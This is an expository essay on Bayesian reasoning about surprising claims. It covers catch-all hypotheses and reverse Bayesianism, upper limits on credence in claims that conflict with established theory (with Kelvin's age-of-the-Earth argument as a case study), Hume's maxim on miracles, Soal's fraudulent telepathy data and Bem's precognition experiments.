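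Alexander's last suggestion is to ask why the claim has come up. If someone wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, they can dismiss it at once. Neom deserves more thought because a government proposes to spend $500 billion on it. In Bayesian terms, the question is how likely the government would be to back the plan if it couldn't work. Alexander thinks this is quite likely, because the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him. He admits that this argument is uncomfortably close to dismissing a view by attacking its supporters' motives, which he thinks always fails.

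### Hypotheses nobody had considered

Sometimes a claim is unfamiliar because nobody has thought of it before. Physicists in 1850 had no prior for special relativity because they had never considered it. If they had divided all their credence among the theories they knew, they would in effect have given relativity a probability of 0, and no evidence could have raised it.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed a remedy, which de Canson (2024) discusses in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. The reasoner adds a catch-all hypothesis, the statement that none of the explanations considered so far is true, and gives it some credence. When somebody thinks of a new explanation, the reasoner takes its prior from the catch-all's credence. John Earman compared the catch-all to a well from which new theories draw their initial probabilities.

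Suppose a family goes to the doctor in January with headaches and nausea. The doctor gives influenza 60%, food poisoning 35% and a catch-all for all other causes 5%. The family then mentions that they all feel better whenever they leave the house. The doctor thinks they would have only a 1% chance of saying this if they had influenza, and 2% if they had food poisoning. Without the catch-all, the remark would simply have made food poisoning slightly more probable than influenza, even though neither explains it well.

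A colleague now suggests carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler, which the doctor had not considered. It would give the family's remark a probability of 80%. The doctor decides that it should have had a prior of 2% from the start, takes this from the catch-all, and applies Bayes' theorem to the remark:

| Hypothesis | Original prior | Prior with the new hypothesis | Probability of the remark | Posterior |
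|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 60% | 60% | 1% | 19% |
| Food poisoning | 35% | 35% | 2% | 22% |
| Carbon monoxide | not considered | 2% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 5% | 3% | 10% | 9% |

The 10% in the last row is a guess, because nobody can say how probable the remark would be under an unknown explanation. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn avoid such guesses in their "open-minded Bayesianism". As de Canson explains, they give the catch-all either an indefinite credence or none at all. The doctor can still work out that carbon monoxide is now about 2.7 times as probable as influenza, since that comparison doesn't involve the catch-all. But the doctor can't work out how probable carbon monoxide is overall, which matters when deciding whether to send the family home.

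*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another drawback of Wenmackers and Romeijn's method. Under suitable conditions, standard Bayesians who start with the true hypothesis on their list will converge on it as evidence accumulates. Wenmackers and Romeijn's method does not guarantee this, and the paper proposes a revised method that restores a version of the guarantee.

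Many philosophers think there is no principled way to choose a credence for the catch-all. De Canson replies that this is no reason to reject the catch-all, and that standard Bayesianism can describe the discovery of a new possibility as learning to make a finer distinction. The doctor had lumped carbon monoxide together with everything else that might be wrong, and now considers it separately.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that the catch-all makes sense to the person using it. They argue that to understand "everything else", the doctor would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those the doctor can't describe. They also mention a model by the economists Grant and Quiggin that bases the catch-all's probability on a person's past experience of overlooking things. This seems a sensible answer to the practical problem. If the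 true cause has been missing from the doctor's first list in one case out of twenty, 5% is a reasonable figure, and the doctor can count those cases without knowing what is missing this time.

Reasoners who leave out the catch-all, the possibility that none of their listed hypotheses is true, never learn from being surprised. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), on how people revise their beliefs about causes, describes an agent who has repeatedly abandoned earlier beliefs but still acts as if certain that the current list of causal models includes the true one. The paper then models an agent who knows the list is incomplete but can't name what is missing.

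### Do the old hypotheses keep their ratios?

When carbon monoxide joined the doctor's list, the priors of influenza and food poisoning stayed in the ratio of 60 to 35. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, turned this into a rule, which they named after the title. If P is a person's credence before learning of a new possibility and P⁺ is the credence afterwards, then for any two old hypotheses A and B,

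$$\frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The idea is that becoming aware of a new possibility need not provide evidence about the old ones. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, someone thinks that tonight's film at the local cinema is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy. Realising that it could also be a drama seems to give them no reason to change the two-to-one ratio.

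Some discoveries also rule out old possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø 2020) gives the example of an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller offers a 50% chance of competing again next month. The athlete then finds out that the drug is highly addictive. Anyone who takes it will need rehabilitation, certainly won't compete next month, and may never compete again. The paper loosens the rule so that only the possibilities that remain after the discovery must keep their probability ratios.

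People seem to follow the rule fairly well. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with unforeseen events, which found no systematic departures from the rule. But participants did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had little reason to foresee one, as if they had assigned almost no probability to the catch-all. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who do expect to discover things they can't yet imagine.

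The rule fails as a general requirement of rationality. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late. An affair now seems much more likely than mere friendship. Then someone else suggests that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This gives friends a reason to meet in secret, so an affair should become less probable relative to friendship. A defender of the rule could say that the person first adds the party to the list of possibilities, keeping the old ratio, and then changes the ratio in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as artificial, since nothing happens between the two steps to justify the change. They accept the rule where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones, as carbon monoxide is to the comparison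 between influenza and food poisoning.

Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) shows how hard it is to repair the rule. In one of her cases, you are about to see a fair ten pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and tails 50% each, so you also give a lion 50%. When you learn that some ten pence coins show Stonehenge instead, heads and tails should stay at 50%, and only the lion should become less probable.

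In the other case, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat. You hear singing in the shower and give 50% credence to its being the landlord and 50% to its being Bob, so you give 50% to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. You should now give less than 50% to the landlord and less than 50% to Bob, and the singer is more likely to be a tenant than the landlord.

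The two cases start with the same numbers and have the same structure, but they call for different changes. In the coin case, the credence in heads keeps its ratio to the credence in tails but not to the credence in the lion, while in the flat, the credence in the landlord keeps its ratio to the credence in Bob but not to the credence in "a tenant". A rule that uses only the earlier credences can't produce both results. The difference comes from other knowledge, namely that the picture on a coin doesn't affect how it lands, whereas another tenant is another person who might sing.

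Mahtani argues that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. You would be only mildly surprised to discover another tenant on your first visit to what looks like shared accommodation, but astonished to discover one in a small flat where you had often stayed with close friends. The possibility had not occurred to you in either place, so the difference must come from what you already knew. This surprise resembles the antiques dealer's feeling about the chair, and can help someone choose a prior for a new idea.

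Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies to Mahtani by separating two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends credences to the new set. On this view, philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. Even a successful rule of that kind would not determine how much credence the new hypothesis should get, because it would cover only the old ones.

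### Choosing a prior for a new hypothesis

In *Reverse Bayesianism and act independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum note that reverse Bayesianism does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. In the doctor's case, the posterior for carbon monoxide depends heavily on how much probability it takes from the catch-all. If it takes 2%, its posterior is 50%, but if it takes 0.1%, its posterior is about 4%, and if it takes 4%, its posterior is about 70%.

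To choose between these figures, the doctor needs to know how often boilers leak and how often leaks make people ill. The doctor's failure to think of carbon monoxide is no evidence about the state of the family's boiler. The credence in carbon monoxide can also exceed the 5% given to the catch-all. If the colleague adds that the clinic has seen several such cases this winter, the doctor should accept that the original 5% was too low and move some credence to carbon monoxide from influenza and food poisoning as well.

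Earman worried that repeatedly taking priors for new theories from the catch-all would leave later theories with smaller and smaller priors. If the catch-all starts at 5% and each new hypothesis takes half of what remains, the first gets 2.5% and the fifth about 0.16%. Yet the order in which people think of hypotheses may be unrelated to which of them is true.

A new hypothesis does deserve suspicion if someone made it up to fit evidence they already had. Suppose a coin lands heads or tails 20 times in no obvious pattern, and an onlooker then proposes that it was bound to land in that exact order. This hypothesis makes the result certain, while a fair coin gives it a probability of about one in a million. But there were about a million such hypotheses, one for each possible order, and before the tosses nobody had a reason to prefer this one. If they share a 5% catch-all equally and the fair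 coin has the other 95%, the posterior odds of the onlooker's hypothesis against the fair coin are 5 to 95, the same as the odds for the whole group before the tosses. The colleague also suggested carbon monoxide after hearing the evidence, but doctors already knew that boilers leak, and can estimate how often from records unrelated to this family.

Never having heard a claim can also be evidence against it, if the listener would probably have heard it had it been true. A Londoner who has never heard that Tower Bridge collapsed last year can be almost certain that it didn't. Not having heard of a bridge collapse in rural Bolivia shows very little, because the news would probably not have reached London. A cardiologist who has never heard of a supposedly standard heart drug has much better grounds for doubt than a patient who hasn't. The king of Siam's ignorance of ice was more like the patient's,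 since he had little chance of hearing about Dutch winters before the ambassador arrived.

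## Conflict with well-confirmed theory

A listener's credence that the energy-creating machine works should depend on how confident they are in the conservation of energy and on how likely the machine would be to work if that law were wrong.

### The upper limit

Let T be a theory and H a claim. Since T is either true or false, the probability of H is the sum of two parts:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid T)\,P(T) + P(H \mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T)$$

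(Every term also depends on K, which the formula leaves out to save space.) If H is incompatible with T, then P(H | T) is 0 and only the second part remains:

$$P(H) = P(H \mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T) \le P(\neg T)$$

So nobody can consistently give H more credence than they give to T being false, the same limit that applied to Hume's laws of nature. The equation also implies that H usually deserves much less than this, because T could be false without H being true. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.9999 in the conservation of energy. If the law fails, it may fail only on the scale of the whole universe, or by far too little to run a motor. The physicist therefore gives the machine a 1% chance of working if the law is false. The credence in the machine should then be 0.01 × 0.0001, or one in a million.

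Suppose another inventor claims to have a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as any on sale. The conservation of energy has no bearing on this claim, so the physicist gives it the same probability, say 1%, whether the law is true or false. The formula then gives 0.01 × 0.9999 + 0.01 × 0.0001, which is 1%. The result would be the same for someone only half convinced of the law. For the physicist, the battery is ten thousand times as credible as the machine, even if a listener finds the two equally surprising.

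A theory can make a claim H very improbable without ruling it out. Physics allows all the air in a room to collect in one half of it, but the probability is so small that almost any doubt about the physics is larger. The second part of the formula then provides nearly all of the credence in H, as it does when the theory rules H out.

A claim's credence gets close to the upper limit only when the claim is the main alternative to T. If only two people could have stolen a painting, the credence that one did it equals the credence that the other didn't. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* derives a similar limit for signs of alien life. An astronomer who concludes at odds of 10 to 1 that aliens caused a signal must put the probability that an undiscovered natural process could explain it below 1 in 11.

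### Grades of conflict

The limit depends on P(¬T), so it matters exactly which statement a claim contradicts. Mill ranked generalisations by their breadth. For modern science, it also helps to ask where people have tested a law and whether the conflict depends on anything besides that law.

| What the claim contradicts | Example | What must be wrong if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Someone can construct a square equal in area to any circle with ruler and compasses | A proof that mathematicians have checked since 1882 |
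| A law, in conditions where people have tested it | A machine made of wheels and magnets gives out more energy than it takes in | The law, in a place where many experiments should have shown the failure |
| A law, outside those conditions | Gravity does not obey quantum theory | The assumption that the law extends that far |
| A law combined with an auxiliary assumption | The Earth is billions of years old (as it seemed to a physicist in 1862) | Either the law or the assumption |
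| An empirical trend | Solar panels will cost more next year than this year | The expectation that the trend will continue |
| A rule of thumb | A large building project will finish early | Nothing, since the rule has known exceptions |

People who think they have squared the circle have usually found a good approximation or used the ruler in a way the rules forbid. Many other mathematical statements that people rely on are not theorems. The computational hardness assumptions behind much of cryptography, for example, are conjectures, so a claim that contradicts one does not belong in the top row.

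The faster-than-light neutrinos reported in 2011 belong in the second row, or close to it, because they would have contradicted special relativity at energies where it had passed many tests. Claims in the third row can deserve far more credence. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, gives a credence of 0.25 to gravity not being quantum, and 0.1 to there being measurements that reveal more than quantum theory allows. Kent, a physicist, admits that these numbers may seem high. Kent's colleague Renato Renner has bet 100 cases of wine against one of Kent's that physics will not go beyond the standard theory of measurement by 2040. These stakes are fair if the chance that it will is about 1%, so presumably Renner thinks the chance is lower and Kent thinks it is higher. A bet like this would make no sense for the machine of wheels and magnets.

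A trend is weaker than a law because it depends on causes that can change. The price of solar panels has fallen enormously over several decades, but it stopped falling for a while in the 2000s when silicon ran short. For trends and rules of thumb, the frequency of past exceptions is a better guide than the upper limit.

### Why a tested law survives in its own range

A deeper theory that replaces an old one must still account for the observations that persuaded people to accept the old one, so it must make nearly the same predictions under the conditions of those observations. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but the two differ noticeably only where gravity is strong or measurements are very precise. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts about 43 seconds of arc (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Newton's theory is a limiting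 case of Einstein's, and engineers can still use it to design bridges.

The law of energy conservation survived in the same way when physicists began to count mass as a form of energy. Burning coal turns only about one ten-billionth of the mass of the fuel and oxygen into heat, too little for a chemist in 1850 to detect with a balance. Uranium fission converts about one thousandth of the mass. The old law is therefore still almost exactly right about steam engines and batteries. Nuclear physics doesn't support the claims of the inventor with the wheels and magnets, because his machine contains no nuclear fuel.

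Someone in 1850 who heard that a kilogram of metal could give off as much heat as thousands of tonnes of coal might have rejected the claim as a violation of the law of conservation of energy. But the claim contradicted the law only if physicists already knew every form of energy, so it belongs in the fourth row of the table.

Newton's theory gave no indication of whether it would fail at high speeds, for antimatter, or where gravity was extremely weak. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists now know more about the limits of their theories. The present theory of known particles and forces, including gravity when it is weak, is an effective field theory, meaning one that applies only up to a certain energy per particle. Unknown processes at higher energies can affect what happens at low energies only slightly, by changing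 how the known particles interact. *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020) describes the decoupling theorems that make this idea precise.

Physicists have explored collisions between individual particles at energies up to about 10^11 electron volts (eV). Chemical reactions involve a few eV. Carroll generously sets the upper limit for everyday life at 10^9 eV, which is high enough to include the nuclear reactions in the Sun but still a hundred times lower than the highest energies physicists have tested.

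Carroll argues that experiments rule out any undiscovered particle or force that would matter at everyday energies. Colliders should be able to produce any particle that interacts appreciably with ordinary matter, unless it is very heavy, and heavy particles would be too rare to matter. Measurements at CERN leave no room for another light particle that interacts even as strongly as a neutrino. (Of the 10^21 or so neutrinos that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one interacts with the body.) Experiments also show that any new force with a range of more than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. Carroll concludes that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, and that the positions of the planets at someone's birth can't affect that person's later life, because no force could carry the influence.

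Carroll does not call this a proof. It could fail if some force depended on how particles are arranged in a brain, if quantum events were less random than they seem, or if the world were not entirely physical. In an earlier piece, Carroll wrote that a nonphysical mind acting on matter would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) objects that physicists would be startled to hear that it would overthrow, say, the spin-statistics theorem, a standard result about how to describe different types of particle. The objection is fair, because the upper limit depends on the credence in the particular statement that H contradicts, and evidence for the rest of physics may not support that statement.

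### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

In the mid-nineteenth century many geologists thought the Earth had existed for an unlimited time. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought this was impossible. In 1867 he asked the geologist Andrew Ramsay whether geological history could have lasted ten billion years, and Ramsay said yes.

Kelvin's argument, in *On the secular cooling of the earth*, written in 1862, starts from the fact that the ground gets warmer with depth, by roughly 1°F every 50 feet. Heat must therefore be flowing out. Kelvin supposed that the Earth was once molten, solidified at a uniform temperature, and had since cooled by conduction, like a hot stone. As the cool outer layer thickens, the rise in temperature with depth becomes more gradual, so its present steepness shows how long the cooling has lasted:

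$$t = \frac{\theta^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}$$

Here θ is how much hotter the rock initially was than the surface, G is the rise in temperature per foot, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, which measures how quickly temperature differences even out in rock. With 7,000°F for θ, 1/50 for G and 400 square feet per year for κ, the estimated age is about 98 million years. Kelvin admitted that nobody knew how high temperatures change the properties of rock, and allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years. By 1895 he favoured about 24 million. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

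Some of Kelvin's criticism was right. The geologist Charles Lyell had suggested that chemical reactions heat the Earth's interior, and that the heat drives electric currents which reverse the reactions, in an endless cycle. Kelvin compared this to a clock that winds itself. Such a cycle does contradict the laws of thermodynamics, and geologists came to accept that the Earth has a finite age.

Energy conservation alone does not rule out an Earth a few billion years old. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) lists three further assumptions behind Kelvin's estimate, namely that the Earth is rigid, that its physical properties are the same throughout, and that it has no undiscovered source of energy. Suppose a Victorian physicist gave energy conservation a credence of 0.9999 and each assumption 0.9, and treated them as independent. The probability that all four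 are true is about 0.73, so the physicist's credence in an Earth that old could be at most 27%. If the physicist had thought energy conservation alone ruled it out, the limit would have been 0.01%.

Kelvin was wrong to assume that the Earth's interior is rigid. John Perry, his former assistant, pointed out in 1895 that if the interior is at least partly fluid, convection stirs it and carries heat up from great depths, which keeps the temperature gradient near the surface steep for much longer. With 50 kilometres of solid rock above a well-stirred interior, Perry found that the measurements fitted any age up to two or three billion years.

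Kelvin assumed rigidity because studies of the tides showed that the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle were as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock might be rigid over a day and still flow over a billion years. Kelvin should have found this easy to accept, because he liked to demonstrate the same behaviour with shoemaker's wax, which feels solid even though bullets placed on top sink to the bottom within a year.

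But Kelvin's published reply, in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, concentrated on another of Perry's suggestions, that rock conducts heat better when it is hot. Experiments counted against this, and *On the Age of the World*, a geological article of the same year, accepted that there was no evidence for Perry's hypothesis. The argument from convection did not depend on hot rock being a better conductor.

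Kelvin's ignorance of radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, does not explain his error, though people often say it does. The American Scientist article shows that including radioactivity would hardly have changed his answer if he had still assumed a rigid Earth. Radioactive heat comes from the whole mantle, which is 2,900 kilometres thick, but in 100 million years conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 kilometres or so.

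Kelvin underestimated the Sun's age because he didn't know its source of energy, nuclear fusion. He calculated that gravity, the only plausible source known at the time, could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for at most 100 million years. In 1899 the geologist Chamberlin, in *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth*, asked whether anyone knew enough about matter inside the Sun to rule out unrecognised sources of heat, and suggested that atoms might contain enormous energies.

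The conflict looked firmer than it was, partly because Kelvin's calculation was so good. Perry said it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", and examined the assumptions instead. Chamberlin warned against "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises". Kelvin also encouraged the impression that geologists were contradicting a physical law. *On Geological Dynamics* placed much of British geology in "direct opposition to the principles of Natural Philosophy". Lyell's endless cycle did conflict with those principles, but a billion-year-old Earth did not.

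The agreement between his estimates of the Earth's age and the Sun's also made Kelvin more confident than he should have been. The range for the Earth was very wide and the figure for the Sun was only a maximum, so the two could easily have agreed even if both were wrong. For both estimates, Kelvin assumed that there was no undiscovered source of energy.

Geologists had their own evidence that the Earth was old, and a physicist could have accepted it without giving up energy conservation. On the numbers above, at least one of the assumptions is about 2,700 times as likely to be false as the law is. An old Earth is therefore almost entirely a reason to doubt the assumptions rather than the law, unless it would be much more likely if the law failed than if an assumption did.

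### If most past theories were false

Astronomers once accepted Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun and planets circle the Earth. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and physicists explained heat by a fluid called caloric. The pessimistic induction is the argument that today's successful theories are probably false because so many past ones were. If P(¬T) should therefore be 0.9 instead of 0.0001, the upper limit on credence in a claim that contradicts T is also 0.9, which excludes very little.

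Whether it does depends on what T is. If T is a complete account of what the world is made of, 0.9 may be reasonable. Carroll thinks that quantum field theory is probably not the right framework for an ultimate theory. But the inventor's machine contradicts the much narrower claim that, to within measurement accuracy, energy is conserved in devices made of wheels and magnets. Physicists could replace their whole picture of matter without giving up this claim, as they have done since 1850.

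Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, offers a second induction from the same history. Whenever earlier physics could reliably distinguish two situations by observation, later physics could too, so future physics will probably distinguish the situations that current physics can. This is compatible with the pessimistic induction, which concerns whether the entities in a theory survive. For example, Joseph Fourier published the heat-flow equation that Kelvin later used in 1822, when many physicists still believed in caloric. Physicists have since abandoned caloric, but engineers still use the equation.

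One possible counterexample is N-rays, a form of radiation that the physicist René Blondlot believed he could detect in the early twentieth century. A visiting physicist showed that Blondlot could not detect them under simple precautions against bias. Gyenis sets the case aside because Blondlot had never been able to distinguish anything. That seems right, but it means that the optimistic induction applies only to results that have passed careful tests. Gyenis also presents the historical record as plausible support, without defending it case by case.

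The pessimistic induction is much more convincing against laws that have been extended beyond the conditions in which they were tested. Kent cites scientists' habitual overconfidence in the current paradigm as one reason to assign a high credence to physics beyond quantum theory.

### If no one can be 99.99% sure of an argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to scientific estimates of very small risks. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

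They give evidence that such flaws are common. One statistical model implies that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. An influential safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. Two researchers found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. It took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth.

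A credence of one in a million in the energy-creating machine already includes a 1 in 10,000 chance that the law of energy conservation is false. Being 99.99% confident in a single published argument would usually be excessive, but the case for energy conservation rests on many tests of different kinds, and independent support reduces doubt quickly. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000.

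Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors in the theory from errors in the model (the description of the particular case) and in the calculation. Suppose the theory is correct with probability 0.9999, the model that connects it to H is adequate with probability 0.99, and the calculation is correct with probability 0.999. The chance that something is wrong is then about 1.1%. If H has a 1% chance of being true when something is wrong, its overall probability is about 1 in 9,000, mostly because of doubt about the model.

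A physicist hardly needs a model to reject an energy-creating machine, because conservation of energy applies whatever the machine's design, but Kelvin needed a model of the Earth's whole interior to estimate its age. His error was a failure of that model, because he left out convection, which physicists already understood. Ord and colleagues instead blame the error on radioactivity and classify it as a failure of theory.

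Doubts about arguments limit how small a credence can reasonably be. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis, for the Large Hadron Collider, because it gave several arguments that black holes from the collider would be harmless, each of which would still apply if the previous ones failed. Yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the analysis, spoke in a lecture of probabilities below 10^-40. Even if the chance that all the arguments fail were only one in a billion, the probability of disaster given that they fail would have to be below 10^-31 for the overall probability to be that low, and the failed arguments could not justify such a number.

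## When strong evidence for an incredible effect points to error

A report of something that conflicts with well-confirmed theory may be true, or it may result from a mistake, fraud or a faulty instrument (the error hypothesis). The lower the prior probability of the reported event, the more a striking report of it supports the error hypothesis.

Hume's maxim was that no testimony establishes a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. If someone told Hume that he had seen a dead man come back to life, Hume would ask whether it was more probable that this person "should either deceive or be deceived" or that it had really happened. With M for the event and t for the testimony, M is more probable than not when

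$$P(t \mid M)\,P(M) > P(t \mid \neg M)\,P(\neg M)$$

The left side is the probability that the event happens and the witness reports it. The right side is the probability that it doesn't happen and the witness reports it anyway.

This follows from Bayes' theorem, so the only dispute is whether Hume meant it. As Millican explains, if "its falsehood" means the probability that this report is false, all things considered, the maxim merely advises people to believe whatever is more probable. Hume seems to have wanted a usable method, weighing the general reliability of that kind of witness against the improbability of the event. His opponent Richard Price also thought that a kind of testimony has a fixed reliability, whatever it reports, and concluded that any event it reports is as probable as the testimony is reliable, however improbable the event was beforehand.

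The two urns of a million balls show that Hume and Price were both wrong. The witness's 1% error rate is far higher than the chance of drawing ball 482,117, so Hume's method rejects a report that is very probably true. Price's method accepts the same witness's report that the single black ball was drawn, which is very probably false.

Millican's repair is to consider the chance of a false report of that particular event. Testimony can make M more probable than not only if

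$$P(t \mid \neg M) < P(M)$$

This assumes that M is less probable than a witness failing to report M when it happens. The chance of a false report of ball 482,117 is about one in 100 million, so the report passes. We can't use the revised maxim to dismiss all miracle reports at once, because we have to estimate how easily each false report could arise.

### Mrs Stewart's 9,410 correct guesses

In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, tested whether Gloria Stewart could tell by telepathy which of five cards another person was looking at. The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed the results in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003). Guessing alone should produce about 7,420 correct answers in 37,100 trials, or 20%, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal reported 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations above that.

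If Mrs Stewart could really get 25.4% of the cards right, her score would be about 10^136 times as probable as it would be by chance. A researcher who considers only chance and telepathy will therefore be practically certain of telepathy, whatever the prior. Jaynes describes how angry such researchers become when other people still don't believe them.

The sceptics are also considering error. Jaynes lists mistakes in the records, a hidden mirror, leaving out Mrs Stewart's bad days, and deliberate fabrication, and thinks one could come up with about a hundred such explanations. Many of them could have produced the reported score as easily as telepathy could. So the data D leave telepathy (T) and error (E) in the ratio of their priors. With a prior of one in a billion for telepathy and one in a thousand for error,

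$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(E \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid E)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(E)} \approx 1 \times \frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-6}$$

The table shows what happens to all three hypotheses as the evidence against chance gets stronger:

| How many times more probable the data are under telepathy or error than under chance | Chance | Error | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no data yet) | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
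| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 in a million |
| 10^136 (Soal's report) | practically 0 | 99.9999% | 1 in a million |

Once the data have ruled out chance, a higher score or more trials of the same kind can't raise credence in telepathy further. Jaynes remarks that publishing sensational data of this sort "defeats its own purpose".

Neither error nor telepathy predicts a score of 9,410 very well. An error could have produced thousands of other scores, and no theory of telepathy predicted a success rate of 25.4%. If the probability under each hypothesis is spread evenly over all possible scores, the probability of this score falls by the same factor of about 180 under both, so the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same.

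The result depends on the priors. Someone who started with a credence of 1% in telepathy and 0.1% in error should end up favoring telepathy over error by 10 to 1.

The table also helps answer an objection Broad made in *Hume's Theory of the Credibility of Miracles*. He argued that if people followed Hume, the first report of an exception to a law would not affect their belief in the law at all, so they would have no reason to investigate. In the table, the report makes telepathy a thousand times more probable than before. That may be enough to justify a better experiment, though it is far from enough for belief.

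### What Soal had done

Soal's other famous subject was Basil Shackleton, whose guesses seemed to match the next card rather than the current one. *S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988) describes the precautions in those experiments. Witnesses attended each session and, at the end, watched someone post a copy of the score sheets to Broad in Cambridge. Broad, who had warned in 1917 how easily honest observers deceive themselves, published a paper in 1944 on the "experimental establishment" of telepathic precognition.

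In 1960 Soal admitted that a participant had reported seeing him change ones into fours and fives on the score sheets. He had previously threatened to sue for libel if his collaborator published the accusation. Scott and a colleague later found statistical signs of these changes in three of the 40 sessions. In 1978 Betty Markwick examined the copies that Soal had sent to Broad and found that Soal had reused long runs of target digits, sometimes with extra digits inserted. The extra digits were nearly always hits.

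According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, Markwick and the psychical researcher Donald West began examining Mrs Stewart's records in 2000 and found that most of the sheets were later copies. Some witnesses' signatures were crude imitations, and Soal's co-worker said that his signature on one sheet was a forgery. Soal had made the copies in the 1950s and sometimes wrote "50" in the date where he meant "40". On the few original score sheets, some of the digits that counted as hits differed from the others in ink or alignment. The encyclopedia, which the Society for Psychical Research publishes, concludes that none of the Stewart experiments can be trusted.

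Jaynes's reasoning didn't depend on identifying the fraud, which matters because early attempts to identify it failed. In the 1950s the psychologist C. E. M. Hansel suggested that the person looking at the cards had secretly switched them. Soal showed that this couldn't explain all the results, but refuting one kind of error removes only that kind's share of the probability of error. The prior for error should therefore include its own catch-all for errors nobody has thought of.

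Broad's 1917 paper gives a good example of such an error. Early in the First World War, many people in Britain said that 80,000 Russian soldiers had passed through the country. The rumour apparently began when someone read a telegram sent to an egg merchant. It said "80,000 Russians are coming", and "Russians" meant Russian eggs. Broad doubted that a future historian would think of this explanation, or find it convincing.

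### Bem's precognition experiments

Chance was not a credible explanation for Soal's data. Evidence for incredible effects is usually much weaker, and in those cases chance and error are both serious possibilities.

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments on precognition with more than 1,000 participants. In the first, 100 Cornell University students saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1% of the time, or in about 828 of 1,560 trials, compared with the 780 expected by chance. With other pictures, they were right 49.8% of the time. Other experiments reversed the order of familiar psychological effects. For example, one tested whether exercises done after a memory test improved performance on it. Eight of the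 nine experiments gave statistically significant results, and the average effect was 0.22 standard deviations.

Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why psychologists must change the way they analyze their data*, argued that Bem had chosen some of the analyses after seeing the data. They also reanalyzed his results with a standard Bayesian test and found the evidence for precognition "weak to nonexistent". The test measures only the likelihood ratio, so this finding doesn't depend on a low prior for precognition.

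A calculation for the first experiment shows how a significant result can be such weak evidence. A true success rate of exactly 53.1% would make 828 hits about 19 times as probable as chance does. But that rate comes from the data, and nobody had predicted it. If precognition could equally well have produced any rate between 50% and 100%, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. The ratio depends on the expected size of the effect, and would be higher for a theory that predicted a small one. Bem and two statisticians questioned several aspects of the Bayesian analysis. Wagenmakers and colleagues replied, in an abstract quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, that their conclusion survived a robustness analysis.

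Other psychologists repeated the experiments. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, ran the memory experiment three times, with 150 participants in total, and found no effect. Muhmenthaler, Dubravac and Meier (2022) repeated three of the experiments online with more than 2,000 participants and found no precognition.

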